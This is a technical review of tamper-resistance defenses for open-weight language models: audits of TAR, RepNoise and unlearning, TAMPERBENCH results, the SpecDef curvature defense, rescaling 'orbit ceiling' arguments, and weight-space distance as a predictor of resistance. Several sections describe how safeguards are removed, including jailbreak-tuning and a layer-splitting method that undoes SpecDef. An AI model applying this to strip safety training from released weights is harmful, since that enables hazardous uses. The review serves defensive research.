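| Model | Score before the attack | At the lowest learning rate | Steps to pass 60% at 30 times that rate |
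|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 48% | passed 60% after 93 steps | 10 |
| Unlearning (Li and colleagues) | 26% | 56% after 510 steps | 23 |
| RepNoise | 33% | 47% after 510 steps | 33 |
| TAR | 29% | 31% after 510 steps | 66 |

At the highest rate, none of the three defenses lasts 70 steps. TAR still takes more than six times as many steps to break as the undefended model, but that is only 56 more steps. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, did not double in any of these runs, which suggests that the attacks had not wrecked the models.

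The learning rate cannot be the whole explanation. The highest rate in this sweep lies between the two used in TAR's training, and Tamirisa and colleagues found that the loss stayed high for 500 steps at similar rates. Rosati and colleagues used a slightly newer Llama model, and differences in the data, the training code or the defended weights may account for the rest. It is therefore hard to give a single figure for TAR's resistance, even at a known learning rate.

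A score of 60% also means different things in different papers. Tamirisa and colleagues measured 70.5% for their undefended model, while the closely related undefended model in this sweep starts at 48%, probably because the teams scored the test differently. An attack that reaches 60% has therefore exceeded the undefended model's starting score in the sweep, but has not yet restored the original score in the audit by Qi and colleagues.

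Chance also affects the sweep's results. Another unlearning method, GradDiff, took an average of 223 steps at five times the lowest rate, with a standard deviation of 248. Those figures would fit two runs that passed 60% after about 80 steps and one that had not passed it by step 510. Rosati and colleagues also propose their own defense, SpecDef. The standard attack on it broke the model at every rate in the sweep, but they also show how an attacker can get around the defense.

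### Searching for the worst settings

Changing one setting at a time can miss combinations that work together. *TAMPERBENCH* partly avoids this problem by using an automatic search, with 40 trials for each of nine attacks on each model. Hossain and colleagues tested 21 models, all with about 8 billion parameters or fewer. Five were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with defenses, including TAR, and for these they used the weights that the defenses' developers had published.

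The benchmark measures refusal rather than hazardous knowledge. StrongREJECT, an automatic grader, scores each answer to a harmful request from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. For every model, including the five with defenses, the most effective attack produced an average score above 0.74.

Jailbreak-tuning was usually the most severe attack. It fine-tunes a model on harmful examples that also contain a trick for getting around refusals, such as a hidden trigger or a particular style. Training pretrained models to follow instructions seemed to affect their tamper resistance in opposite directions in the Llama-3 and Qwen3 families, so a developer cannot assume that a result from one family applies to another.

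When Hossain and colleagues raised the limit on lost general ability from 10% to 20%, the harmfulness scores rose further, with large jumps for two of the smaller Qwen3 models. With no limit, the search found models that complied with nearly any request but might be too damaged to give useful help. Hossain and colleagues measured general ability with MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. When that score fell by at least 10%, the scores on four other tests of ability fell by as much in 79% to 89% of cases, so MMLU-Pro is a reasonable but imperfect stand-in for general ability.

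An attacker who repeated the whole search for one model would have to run 360 trials. Hossain and colleagues therefore also report an average over the malicious attacks, which gives some idea of how much searching an attacker would need to do. A model that fails against one attack in nine is harder to break than a model that fails against all nine, provided the attacker does not know which attack to choose. Once somebody publishes which trial succeeded, the difference mostly disappears, because an attacker needs only about 8.5 bits of information to pick that trial out of the 360 and can skip the rest.

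Even this search leaves out attacks that need no optimization. *TAMPERBENCH* includes one that alters a model's internal calculations while it runs. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues more generally that people who run a model themselves can often manipulate prompts or internal calculations without any training and with far fewer resources.

### Scoring the whole path

Most of these audits report a score at the end of a run or the step at which it passed a threshold. Either can hide a lot. Suppose one model scores 25% for 490 steps and then jumps to 60%, while another reaches 60% after 20 steps and stays there. After 500 steps their scores are the same. An auditor can separate them by averaging the harmful score $s$ over the whole path:

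$$\bar{s} = \frac{1}{T}\int_0^T s(\theta_t)\,dt$$

With $T = 500$, the average is about 26% for the first model and 59% for the second. The average does not depend on an arbitrary threshold, and it is less sensitive to when the auditor stops. For the repeats in which TAR resisted for 500 steps and then became unpredictable, it would reflect both the long resistance and the unpredictable results that followed.

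This is probably the best that a measure based on one path can do, but it still averages over models that the attacker would throw away. Somebody who saves a copy of the weights every ten steps can keep the most harmful copy and ignore the rest, so the highest score along the path is the one that counts:

$$\max_{t \le T} s(\theta_t) \ge \bar{s}$$

The average helps estimate how long a particular procedure would take to do damage, for instance when a company fine-tunes a model without meaning any harm. It is much less useful for predicting what a determined attacker could do, because the attacker can also choose a different procedure. For the TAR model at the lowest learning rate in the sweep, the average was probably about 30%, but that figure can't be used to predict what happens at higher rates.

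### Trying to build the worst model

A developer can also look for the most harmful model directly. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI tried to estimate how dangerous its own open weights could become in the hands of a capable attacker. It put substantial effort into producing a harmful model and then measured what the model could do, whereas in most audits, the auditor chooses a standard attack and tests whether the safeguard survives it.

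Any model built this way from the released weights is in the reachable set for the developer's budget, so its abilities are a minimum for what an attacker with that budget could achieve. If the model is dangerous, the safeguard has failed at that budget. If it isn't, the result is more reassuring than a failed 500-step attack, because the developer knows the model well and has a larger budget than most attackers. Another team might still produce a more dangerous model with better data or a method nobody had thought of when the developer ran its tests.

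### What a rating could promise

Qi and colleagues suggest making more modest claims, modeled on the ratings for safes. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. It does not cover an hour-long attack or the use of explosives. A similar rating for TAR would list the optimizers, learning rates, data and number of steps used in the tests, to make clear that it does not cover every attack. Qi and colleagues add that protection against weaker threats, such as fine-tuning that accidentally removes refusals, can be useful even when it does not stop a deliberate attacker.

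The comparison with safes overstates the security of open weights in one respect. A burglar has to work on the safe itself and may get only one try, while someone who downloads a model can copy it, run hundreds of attacks in private and start again from the original weights after every failure. Attack tools also improve after the model is released.

The safeguard on the TAR model in the sweep lasts at most 66 steps against an attacker who can choose the learning rate. A better attack could remove it in fewer steps, and the sweep, like any set of tests, cannot establish a minimum.

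## Why slowing training does not put harmful models out of reach

Tests cannot establish a minimum number of steps, but optimization theory might, because it predicts how quickly gradient descent lowers a loss. A developer could therefore look for weights from which every gradient-based attack is slow. Recent work has used this approach to build a defense that stops standard fine-tuning almost completely. It has also shown that the slowdown depends on how the model is parameterized, which an attacker can change without changing what the model computes.

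### Steep and flat directions

Take a model with two weights, $x$ and $y$, and the loss

$$L(x, y) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(x^2 + 0.0001\,y^2\right)$$

The loss is lowest when both weights are zero. Curvature is the rate at which the slope changes as a weight moves, and here it is 1 for $x$ and 0.0001 for $y$. Each step of gradient descent at learning rate $\eta$ multiplies a weight's distance from zero by $1 - \eta h$, where $h$ is the curvature for that weight.

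At a learning rate of 1, $x$ reaches zero in one step, while $y$ keeps 99.99% of its distance from the minimum. Cutting the loss along $y$ a hundredfold requires cutting that distance tenfold, which takes about 23,000 steps (from $0.9999^t = 0.1$).

A higher learning rate would speed up $y$, but above 2 each step carries $x$ past zero and leaves it further away than before, and the loss explodes. The steepest direction therefore limits the learning rate, and the flattest direction then determines how long training takes.

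We can now measure the second weight in units a hundred times larger, so that $z = y/100$. The loss becomes $\tfrac{1}{2}(x^2 + z^2)$, both curvatures are 1, and a single step at a learning rate of 1 reaches the minimum. Only the coordinates have changed, so the starting and finished models are the same as before.

A defender can use the same trick in reverse, starting from the well-scaled loss and measuring $x$ in units a hundred times larger, which raises the curvature in $x$ to 10,000. A learning rate of 1 now multiplies the size of the error in $x$ by 9,999 at every step, so the attacker has to use a rate of about 0.0001, and the other weight again needs 23,000 steps.

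How much this slows the attacker depends on the optimizer. Nesterov's accelerated method, which carries part of each step over into the next, needs only about 390 steps on the badly scaled loss. Newton's method divides the slope in each direction by the curvature in that direction, so it needs one step whatever the units.

### How SpecDef works

In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati and colleagues turned this idea into a defense called SpecDef, short for spectral deformation. Each layer of a neural network multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix of weights. A singular value is the factor by which the matrix stretches lists that point in one particular direction. SpecDef changes the singular values in three steps:

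1. The developer picks a few layers. Most of the experiments used five, chosen at random.
2. In each layer, SpecDef multiplies the largest singular values (usually 25 of them) by a large number $\alpha$, such as 10,000.
3. It inserts an extra layer next to the altered one that shrinks the same directions by the same factor.

If the original matrix is $W = U\Sigma V^\top$, where $\Sigma$ lists the singular values, and $\tilde\Sigma$ is the list after inflation, the two new matrices are

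$$W' = U\tilde\Sigma V^\top, \qquad W_{\text{comp}} = U\Sigma\tilde\Sigma^{-1}U^\top$$

and $W_{\text{comp}}W' = W$. The outputs stay the same apart from rounding errors. Even at a multiplier of 1 billion, scores on general benchmarks moved by no more than about one point. Treating ten layers of a 20-billion-parameter model took less than 15 seconds.

A layer with one weight shows why this disrupts training. Suppose the weight is 1, and SpecDef replaces it with two weights, 10,000 followed by 0.0001. Adding 0.001 to the second weight changes their product from 1 to 11. The attacker has to lower the learning rate until updates no longer cause such large jumps, and at that rate the rest of the model hardly changes. Rosati and colleagues aim to force the rate so low that updates have no numerical effect. They note that many language models learn nothing at rates below about one millionth.

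A defense that leaves every output unchanged also leaves the model able to do everything it could do before, including anything harmful. SpecDef therefore has to be combined with another safeguard, which it protects. In the tests on hazardous biology, Rosati and colleagues applied it to a model that had already been through unlearning.

### What the curvature bound proves

The curvature of a real model is a table of second derivatives called the Hessian, with one entry for every pair of weights. With 8 billion weights, the table is far too large to calculate. Rosati and colleagues instead prove a lower bound on the highest curvature. The bound is the largest singular value of one chosen weight matrix, multiplied by factors for the data and the other layers, and by two numbers between 0 and 1 that describe how well the matrix's main directions line up with those of the neighboring matrices.

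Inflating a singular value therefore raises the lower bound on curvature in proportion, as long as the other factors stay above zero. If the directions are perpendicular, the bound is zero and gives no information. Inflating 25 singular values instead of one gives SpecDef more chances that the directions align well.

Rosati and colleagues checked the bound on networks small enough that they could calculate the whole Hessian. When they raised the chosen singular value from 1 to 1,000, the average bound rose from about 0.3 to 309, and the actual highest curvature rose from about 1.5 to 580.

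High curvature does not prove that an attack is slow, however. The standard results give a number of steps that is enough for an attacker to succeed. For Nesterov's method on a convex (bowl-shaped) loss, that number is

$$k = \sqrt{\frac{2L\,\lVert\theta_0 - \theta_*\rVert^2}{\epsilon}} - 1$$

where $L$ is a limit on the curvature, $\theta_0$ the starting weights, $\theta_*$ the solution, and $\epsilon$ the remaining loss that the attacker will accept. Raising $L$ weakens the attacker's guarantee of success without giving the developer a guarantee of failure, because a particular attack can finish much earlier.

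In the two-weight example, if $x$ and $y$ both start at 1, the first step removes 99.99% of the total loss, although the curvatures differ by a factor of 10,000. An attacker who only needs to reduce the loss to a tenth of its original value is finished after that step. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* raises the same objection to defenses that increase the ratio between the highest and lowest curvature. These defenses' guarantees usually assume particular learning rates and a loss that curves upward by at least a fixed amount everywhere. The loss can still fall quickly if the harmful gradient is large at the released weights.

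The argument has another gap. The proof controls the curvature of the network's output, which largely determines the curvature of the loss while the model fits the attack data badly. Rosati and colleagues note that as the fit improves, a different term can become dominant and partly cancel the effect.

### Tests against different optimizers

The case for SpecDef therefore rests mainly on experiments. Without SpecDef, the unlearned Llama model with 8 billion parameters passed 60% on WMDP-bio after 26 to 120 steps, depending on the learning rate. With SpecDef at a multiplier of 10,000, perplexity at least doubled in every run at all five learning rates, usually within about ten steps, and WMDP-bio scores ended near 20%, which is worse than guessing. Rosati and colleagues count this collapse as a success for the defense, which seems fair because a model this damaged does not belong to the harmful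 set.

A multiplier that is too small can speed up the attack. Fine-tuning a Llama model on harmful conversations at the lowest learning rate took about 293 steps without SpecDef but only 33 with a multiplier of 1,000. On a 20-billion-parameter model, the same multiplier cut a LoRA attack from 580 steps to 16. Larger gradients speed up training as long as they don't make the model collapse. In both cases, perplexity doubled in at least one run but not all. Only a multiplier of 1 million made every run on the harmful conversations collapse. A developer who chose 10,000 because it worked for biology would have underprotected the model's refusals.

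Newton's method is unaffected by bad units in the two-weight example, so optimizers that use curvature are an obvious way to attack SpecDef. Rosati and colleagues tried three. Sophia and AdaHessian estimate part of the Hessian during training, while Muon rebalances each matrix of updates so that no direction dominates. Muon did best. At its lowest learning rate and a multiplier of 10,000, some runs avoided collapse and the average WMDP-bio score reached 50%, but every run collapsed at 100,000. Sophia failed even at a multiplier of 1,000.

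These optimizers only approximate Newton's method, and the curvature of a real network changes as the weights move but is constant in the example. Their failure is good evidence that an attacker cannot get past SpecDef just by choosing a more sophisticated optimizer from a standard library. But all of these attacks start from the weights exactly as the developer published them.

### Undoing the defense

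An attacker who knows about SpecDef can multiply each inflated matrix by the extra one next to it. The product is the original matrix, and the model trains as it did before. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge this. They think a developer could disguise the extra layers, but they did not try, because they had found an attack that works without locating them.

That attack follows from two theorems. Theorem 7 concerns methods that leave a model's outputs unchanged and can raise its highest curvature without limit. It states that any such method has to work by changing the weight matrices, under these assumptions:

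- The network is a chain of weight matrices with simple nonlinear functions between them.
- Those functions are roughly non-expansive, meaning that they do not enlarge differences between their inputs, and the same is true of their first two derivatives.
- The input data have a maximum size.

If the data and the nonlinear functions can contribute only limited curvature, any unlimited increase in curvature has to come from the weights. Rosati and colleagues extend the result to attention and normalization, which are standard parts of language models, under further technical conditions.

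Theorem 8 gives the cost of reversing the increase. Let $M$ be the largest singular value in any of the network's $n$ weight matrices. An attacker can bring the largest value down to $M^{1/k}$ by adding at most $(k-1)n$ layers. Each layer becomes a chain of $k$ layers that share the stretching between them. One layer that stretches by a million, for example, becomes two that stretch by 1,000 or three that stretch by 100. If training can tolerate singular values up to $m$, the attacker needs

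$$k \ge \frac{\log M}{\log m}$$

so the cost rises with the logarithm of the developer's multiplier. Squaring the multiplier only doubles $k$.

Rosati and colleagues tested this first on a Llama model with SpecDef on a single layer. The numbers below are the steps needed to pass 60% on WMDP-bio:

| Layers the attacker added | No defense | Multiplier 100,000 | Multiplier 1 million | Multiplier 1 billion |
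|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | collapsed | collapsed | collapsed |
| 1 | 80 | 130 | collapsed | collapsed |
| 2 | 30 | 80 | 100 | collapsed |
| 3 | 80 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

The results fit the formula well. The attack succeeded whenever splitting the multiplier evenly gave factors of about 316 or less, and failed whenever it gave factors of 1,000 or more. Three extra layers were enough for the attack to succeed against a multiplier of 1 billion.

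Applying SpecDef to every layer is more expensive for both sides. In a test on SmolLM2, a small model with 360 million parameters, the extra layers increased the size to 876 million before any attack. To undo the defense, the attacker had to enlarge that model further:

| Multiplier | Size the attacker needed, compared with the defended model |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | about 4 times |
| 1 million | about 6 times |
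| 10 million | about 10 times |

These sizes grow faster than the logarithm of the multiplier, which would raise the size multiple from 4 to only about 5.6. Rosati and colleagues explain that moderate singular values multiply from layer to layer, so each layer's singular values have to be smaller when many layers are inflated. If the size multiple equals the number of factors per layer, the tolerable stretch per factor fell from about 18 to 10 and then to 5. The size multiples are rough. For the largest multiplier, they report 4.99 billion parameters in total, which is 5.7 times 876 million, though they say the count ignores some layers. Still, a hundredfold increase in the multiplier raised the required size only two and a half times.

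The attacker's memory use and time per step grew by less than the model's size. At the largest multiplier, memory use rose from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary gaming graphics card, and the time per step rose from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds. After training, the attacker could multiply each chain of added layers back into one matrix, returning the model to its normal size. The developer's legitimate users would run the enlarged model every day unless they merged the layers too.

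The definition of durability makes the limit of this approach explicit. Write $\theta$ for the weights before SpecDef, $\theta'$ for the defended weights, and $U$ for a program that turns $\theta'$ back into $\theta$. If $U$ needs compute $c_U$ and takes $b_U$ bits to describe, then, apart from a few bits to join two programs together,

$$R(\theta; c, n, b) \subseteq R(\theta'; c + c_U,\; n,\; b + b_U)$$

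because an attacker can run $U$ first and then do whatever would have worked on the original. SpecDef adds at most $c_U$ and $b_U$ to what the attacker needs, and it adds no examples at all. Merging matrices takes a few multiplications, and published instructions reduce $b_U$ to almost nothing. Even an attacker who uses the more expensive method and pays ten times as much compute has lost only the equivalent of 3.3 bits of information.

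### Does this apply to every way of slowing training?

Rosati and colleagues conclude that any safety method for open weights that works by maximizing convergence time is vulnerable to their attack, but the theorems support a narrower claim.

Their argument for the broad version is that a developer has only three ways to slow gradient descent. The first is to release weights at a bad local minimum, where every small change raises the loss. Such minima seem to be rare in large networks and computationally infeasible to find, and an attacker can escape them by adding noise. The second is to put the weights far from any harmful solution, which is difficult because fine-tuning rarely has to move weights far. The remaining way is to change the curvature of the loss, which, by Theorem 7, the developer can do only through the weight matrices.

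But Theorem 7 covers only defenses that preserve the model's outputs, and most defenses in the audits, including TAR and RepNoise, are designed to change them. Training has overwritten the original weights of such a model, so there may be no program $U$ that restores them. These defenses failed for other reasons, such as a change in learning rate.

The theorem also concerns unlimited increases in curvature, but a developer might accept a large but limited slowdown. A developer can also slow training by making the loss flatter instead of steeper. BECON, the defense in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, combines curvature control with plateaus, regions where the harmful gradient is close to zero. Rosati and colleagues suspect that some earlier defenses get their limited resistance from reduced curvature. They argue that flattening is even easier to defeat because a flat loss tolerates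 a much higher learning rate, but that argument is separate from the theorem and has its own evidence.

The assumption about nonlinear functions also excludes some designs. *Gradient Immunity* (2026) proposes a defense with a cubic layer. Cubing is not non-expansive, because the slope of $x^3$ is $3x^2$, which is 300 at $x = 10$ and has no upper limit. The function is also almost flat near zero, so it can slow training there without any large singular value. The defense therefore seems to fall outside Theorem 7. That does not make it secure, since an attacker can edit or replace a layer, but someone would have to show how much work that takes.

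The two theorems show that raising curvature through the weights, while keeping the outputs fixed, cannot stop an attacker who is willing to change the architecture. It is still unknown whether some other slowdown would be hard to reverse, meaning that reversing it would require a lot of compute or a long secret. Rosati and colleagues suggest looking at traditional security methods for this, such as functional encryption, which lets someone calculate a chosen function of data without seeing the data, and hardware that proves which software it is running.

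### The same model in other coordinates

*Removing Information Content*, which Rosati and colleagues published in October 2026, contains a more general result that requires no extra layers. In many networks, the existing weights can be rescaled without changing the outputs. In the attention layers of a language model, for instance, the model multiplies a list of numbers called a query by another called a key and uses only the product. Doubling all the query weights and halving all the key weights therefore leaves the outputs the same.

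Let the matrix $A$ carry out such a rescaling, so that $L(A\theta) = L(\theta)$ for all weights $\theta$. Differentiating both sides gives

$$\nabla L(A\theta) = A^{-\top}\,\nabla L(\theta)$$

where $A^{-\top}$ is the transpose of the inverse of $A$. An attacker who starts from the rescaled weights $\theta'_0 = A\theta_0$ takes ordinary steps, $\theta'_{t+1} = \theta'_t - \eta\nabla L(\theta'_t)$. To see what these steps do in the original coordinates, multiply them by $A^{-1}$ and write $\theta_t = A^{-1}\theta'_t$:

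$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,A^{-1}A^{-\top}\,\nabla L(\theta_t)$$

Rescaling the weights once, before training, therefore has the same effect as multiplying every later gradient by $A^{-1}A^{-\top}$. Optimization researchers call such a matrix a preconditioner and use it to speed up training on badly scaled losses. If $A$ multiplies one group of weights by 32 and divides another by 32, the first group moves 1,024 times more slowly and the second 1,024 times faster.

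The change of units in the two-weight example works the same way. There $A$ divides $y$ by 100, so the preconditioner multiplies the gradient for $y$ by 10,000, which exactly compensates for the low curvature. But the example required rewriting the loss in new units, whereas an attention layer runs the rescaled weights with the same code.

This limits what a certificate can promise. Suppose that a developer calculates some quantity $\gamma$ from the released model, and that $\gamma$ is the same for all equivalent sets of weights. Anything that depends only on the model's outputs has this property. Suppose also that a formula $B$ turns $\gamma$ into a minimum number of steps for an attack $A_0$, valid for every release. All the equivalent versions then receive the same minimum, including the one that is quickest to attack:

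$$B(\gamma(\theta)) \le \inf_{g}\,\tau^{\epsilon}(g\theta; A_0)$$

where $g$ runs over all the function-preserving rescalings. Mathematicians call the set of equivalent versions an orbit, so this is an orbit ceiling. The minimum could still be large if every version in the orbit were slow to attack, but the developer would have to prove that.

Rosati and colleagues rescaled the query and key weights of an unlearned copy of BERT-Tiny by a factor of 32, and it recovered in 25 steps instead of 280. Both runs used the same batches of data and the same candidate learning rates. The outputs and internal representations were identical at the start, so the difference cannot come from how much the unlearning removed. This is a single pair of runs from one random seed on a very small model, so the 11-fold difference may not be typical. Rosati and colleagues also found that rescaling changed which of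 O'Brien and colleagues' much larger models recovered faster.

A developer might respond by using a measure that depends on the coordinates, such as curvature. The orbit ceiling does not apply to such a measure, but an attacker can change its value by rescaling the weights. *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (Opazo, 2026) describes a similar problem with a measure of flatness at the last layer of a classifier. A classifier's probabilities depend only on the differences between its scores, so adding the same numbers to the weights for every class changes no prediction, but it can make the measure arbitrarily large. Even a routine choice of reference class doubles the measure on average. Opazo fixes this by centering the weights, which gives the lowest value among all equivalent versions. A certificate of tamper resistance similarly needs the lowest attack time over all equivalent versions,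 which is much harder to calculate.

The derivation is exact only for plain gradient descent, and other optimizers need their own analysis. If the attacker trains only some of the weights, a rescaling that affects only the others does not change training. A network also allows only certain rescalings, so the attacker cannot use an arbitrary preconditioner. These limits reduce the attacker's choice of shortcuts, but they do not guarantee a minimum amount of training for an attack, because the attacker can also choose the optimizer and which weights to train.

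### Accidents and determined attackers

Slowing training can still be useful when nobody is trying to defeat it. Rosati and colleagues distinguish a "safety regime", which has no adversary, from a "security regime", in which motivated attackers have varying skills and budgets. They recommend convergence control for the safety regime, but say their own method of convergence control cannot serve as a guarantee in the security regime.

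Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals without doing much other damage. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) found that accuracy on a set of science questions fell by only about 10%, far less than refusals did. Much of the change was in a few weight matrices near the output, where the safety loss became more sharply curved. Somebody who adapts a model to a new task may not notice that its refusals have weakened. A defense that makes the training run collapse would at least alert them.

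A defense that slows all training would prevent ordinary users from adapting the model, which is the reason many people choose open weights. SpecDef slows training on all data, and Rosati and colleagues list this as a limitation. Users whose harmless projects keep collapsing have good reason to look for a fix and share it, and the shared instructions would also help attackers. To be useful in the safety regime, a defense probably has to resist only harmful training.

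Among newer defenses, BECON largely preserves a model's ability to learn harmless tasks. *Gradient Immunity* checked its defended models every 20 steps as they continued training on safe data. In all six combinations of model and data, the threshold that separates safe from harmful requests shifted early and then settled, and most safe requests stayed on the safe side of it.

Rosati and several of the same colleagues followed up SpecDef in July 2026 with *Distribution-specific curvature control with finite-sample guarantees for open-weight safety*. As its title indicates, the paper aims to control curvature for particular kinds of data and to give guarantees based on a limited number of examples. In *Removing Information Content*, Rosati and colleagues describe the convergence guarantees of this line of work as holding "under specified attack assumptions". Such a guarantee can be useful against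 accidents, because someone who fine-tunes a model with standard software has no reason to violate the assumptions. An attacker does have a reason to violate them, since the guarantee sets no minimum number of steps for attacks outside those assumptions.

Low-skilled attackers fall between the two regimes. Someone who can run a fine-tuning program but cannot edit a model's architecture would probably give up on a model protected by SpecDef, at least until somebody else published a repaired copy. Rosati and colleagues expect the need for a large training budget to deter only attackers with little skill or money, not a state that wants help with weapons.

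## Weight-space distance as a measure of reach

A developer could also ignore the attacker's route and measure how far the weights have to travel. For two models with the same architecture and weights $\theta$ and $\theta'$, this weight-space distance is

$$\lVert\theta - \theta'\rVert = \sqrt{\sum_i (\theta_i - \theta'_i)^2}$$

A developer who has both the original and the defended model can calculate the weight-space distance between them without running any attacks. However, a large distance may not prevent attackers from reaching harmful models.

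### Why distance might slow an attacker

The standard results on training speed depend on the distance between the starting weights and the solution. For Nesterov's method, the number of steps sufficient for success grows in proportion to this distance. For plain gradient descent on a smooth loss, Rosati and colleagues give a number that grows with the square of the distance, so doubling the distance quadruples it. As with curvature, these results don't set a minimum, so an attacker may need fewer steps.

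Distance does give a true minimum if something limits the length of each step. An attacker who has to cover a distance $d$ in steps no longer than $\delta$ needs at least

$$T \ge \frac{d}{\delta}$$

steps. A distance of 10 takes at least 1,000 steps of length 0.01. But $\delta$ depends on the learning rate, which the attacker chooses.

Small changes to the weights are also easy to lose by accident. If unlearning moves a weight from 0.50 to 0.51 and someone then rounds the weights to the nearest tenth, the change disappears. This kind of rounding, called quantization, can revive unlearned knowledge in language models, possibly because unlearning tends to move each weight very little.

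Rosati and colleagues nevertheless doubt that distance can work as a defense, partly because methods that try to increase it by raising the loss have proved ineffective.

### Moving image classifiers away from the original

Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) provide the main evidence for distance as a measure of reach in *From Dormant to Deleted*. They studied image classifiers small enough that they could also train the ideal comparison, a model that had never seen the images the others were supposed to forget.

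Most of the experiments used ResNet-18, a network with about 11 million weights, trained on 50,000 small images in ten classes. The unlearning target was 500 unusual pictures of airplanes. The comparison model labeled just under half of these correctly, so a much higher score after an attack would show that the unlearned network had retained information about them. Typical airplanes would have been useless for this test because the comparison model labels nearly all of them correctly.

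The attack trained the network for ten more passes through the retained training images, with a few forgotten images added in some runs. Several unlearning methods failed even without the forgotten images. Accuracy on the forgotten airplanes rose from around 50% to nearly 100%, while the comparison model stayed at about 50%. Applying TAR as a second stage did not help.

Siddiqui and colleagues then measured how far each method had moved the weights. Tamper resistance generally increased with this distance, and the methods that failed worst had moved the weights least. They show this in a plot but don't report a correlation coefficient.

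They also designed defenses to increase the distance. Weight Distortion adds random noise to every weight and then repairs the network by training it on the retained images. Weight Dist Reg rewards distance from the original directly during training. The results below compare Weight Distortion with an older method, catastrophic forgetting, which trains on the retained images while steadily shrinking the weights. The attack used no forgotten images:

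| Unlearning | Forgotten images, before attack | Forgotten images, after attack | Ordinary test images, after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic forgetting, 1 pass | 100% | 100% | 93.7% |
| Catastrophic forgetting, 30 passes | 77.8% | 93.6% | 93.2% |
| Catastrophic forgetting, 100 passes | 41.8% | 66.1% | 92.8% |
| Weight Distortion, 1 pass | 43.5% | 61.1% | 90.1% |
| Weight Distortion, 100 passes | 45.8% | 58.6% | 89.6% |

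Weight Distortion gets most of its resistance after a single pass, but it lowers ordinary accuracy by three or four points. Across the experiments, the most resistant methods had the lowest test accuracy.

Some results fit the pattern less well. Weight Dist Reg was among the most resistant methods on ResNet-18, but it failed on ResNet-34, which has almost twice as many weights. Siddiqui and colleagues suspect the failure came from the settings, which they had copied from the smaller network. On a set of higher-resolution images, Weight Dist Reg left accuracy on the forgotten images at 84.4% before any attack, against 67.5% for the comparison model. The attack then lowered it to 73.9%. The low score after the attack therefore doesn't show that the method had removed anything.

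Moving the weights far may work mainly because it destroys much of what the network learned, so the repair stage resembles training a new network. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) makes this connection explicit with a defense that repeatedly blends the trained weights with random ones. After enough repetitions, the weights would look like those of an untrained network.

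### Linear mode connectivity

Siddiqui and colleagues also looked at the models that lie between the original $\theta_0$ and the unlearned $\theta_1$. The straight line between them consists of the blends

$$\theta(t) = (1-t)\,\theta_0 + t\,\theta_1, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1$$

If the loss rises along this line, the rise is called a barrier. One common measure of its height is

$$B = \max_t L(\theta(t)) - \max\{L(\theta_0), L(\theta_1)\}$$

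Two models have linear mode connectivity if there is no barrier, or rise in loss, along the straight line between their weights. Siddiqui and colleagues found no barrier between the original model and a network unlearned with SCRUB, one of the methods that failed, but a high barrier between the original and the comparison model. This suggests that SCRUB left the network in the same low-loss region as the original, from which further training could easily take it back.

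To test barriers as a defense, Siddiqui and colleagues used connectivity-based fine-tuning, which raises the loss halfway along the line. It produced a larger barrier than the other methods but little distance, and it was less resistant than the distance-based defenses, though it did much better on a data set with 100 classes. They conclude that distance predicts resistance more reliably than barriers do.

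### Which weights moved

Weight-space distance is the same for an edit that removes the relevant knowledge and an equally large edit elsewhere. In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) therefore compare distance with the forget-retain alignment gap, a score for where the changes fall.

Each weight $W_{ij}$ in a layer multiplies an input $x_j$. During fine-tuning, the gradient for that weight is proportional to $x_j$, so a weight whose input is zero on all the attacker's data gets no gradient. If unlearning changes weights that matter for the forgotten text but are inactive on retained text, fine-tuning on retained text will mostly leave those changes in place.

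The score measures how well an edit targets such weights. Let $x_j^f$ be the typical size of an input on text to forget, and $x_j^r$ its size on text to retain. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, each weight gets two importance values:

$$F_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\,\frac{x_j^f}{x_j^r}, \qquad R_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\,\frac{x_j^r}{x_j^f}$$

With $D$ as the list of squared changes to the weights, the score is

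$$\cos(F, D) - \cos(R, D)$$

where the cosine is 1 if two lists have the same proportions and near 0 if their large entries fall in different places.

In an example with two weights of size 1, the first has an input of 4 on text to forget and 1 on text to retain, and the second has the reverse. Then $F = (4, 0.25)$ and $R = (0.25, 4)$. Changing only the first weight by 1 gives a distance of 1 and a score of about 0.94. Changing both by 1 increases the distance to 1.41 but reduces the score to zero.

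Chen and colleagues tested both predictors on TOFU, a benchmark in which language models learn and then unlearn facts about invented authors. They used five unlearning methods, two Llama models with about 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, and three sizes of forget set, which gave 30 checkpoints (saved models). They excluded models that had collapsed. The attack was one pass over the forgotten and retained data. They measured recovery as the increase in extraction strength, which is high when a model can complete a forgotten answer word for word from a short opening.

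The Spearman correlation compares two rankings and runs from −1 to 1. A good predictor of resistance should have a strongly negative correlation with recovery. One of the five methods, forget-retain pruning (FRP), is Chen and colleagues' own and uses the same importance values as the score, so they repeated the calculation without it:

| Checkpoints | Distance | Alignment score |
|---|---|---|
| All 30 | −0.36 | −0.78 |
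| Without FRP | −0.10 | −0.74 |
| Smaller model, without FRP | −0.36 | −0.85 |
| Larger model, without FRP | +0.13 | −0.71 |

With 30 independent checkpoints, −0.36 would be about the weakest correlation that the usual 5% test could distinguish from chance, but these checkpoints are not independent because each method accounts for six of them. Without FRP, distance has almost no predictive value.

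The correlations reported for the score need more caution. Chen and colleagues also list the distance, score and recovery for individual checkpoints. Without FRP, ranking these checkpoints by distance reproduces the reported correlations for both models. Ranking them by the listed scores gives only about −0.3 for each model, and rounding can't explain the difference. The score's reported correlations may come from a different version of the score. This doesn't weaken the evidence against distance, but the score's advantage needs independent confirmation.

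The individual results for the smaller model, after unlearning a tenth of the authors, show where both predictors go wrong:

| Model | Distance from original | Alignment score | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without the forgotten facts | 3.3 | not reported | 0.010 |
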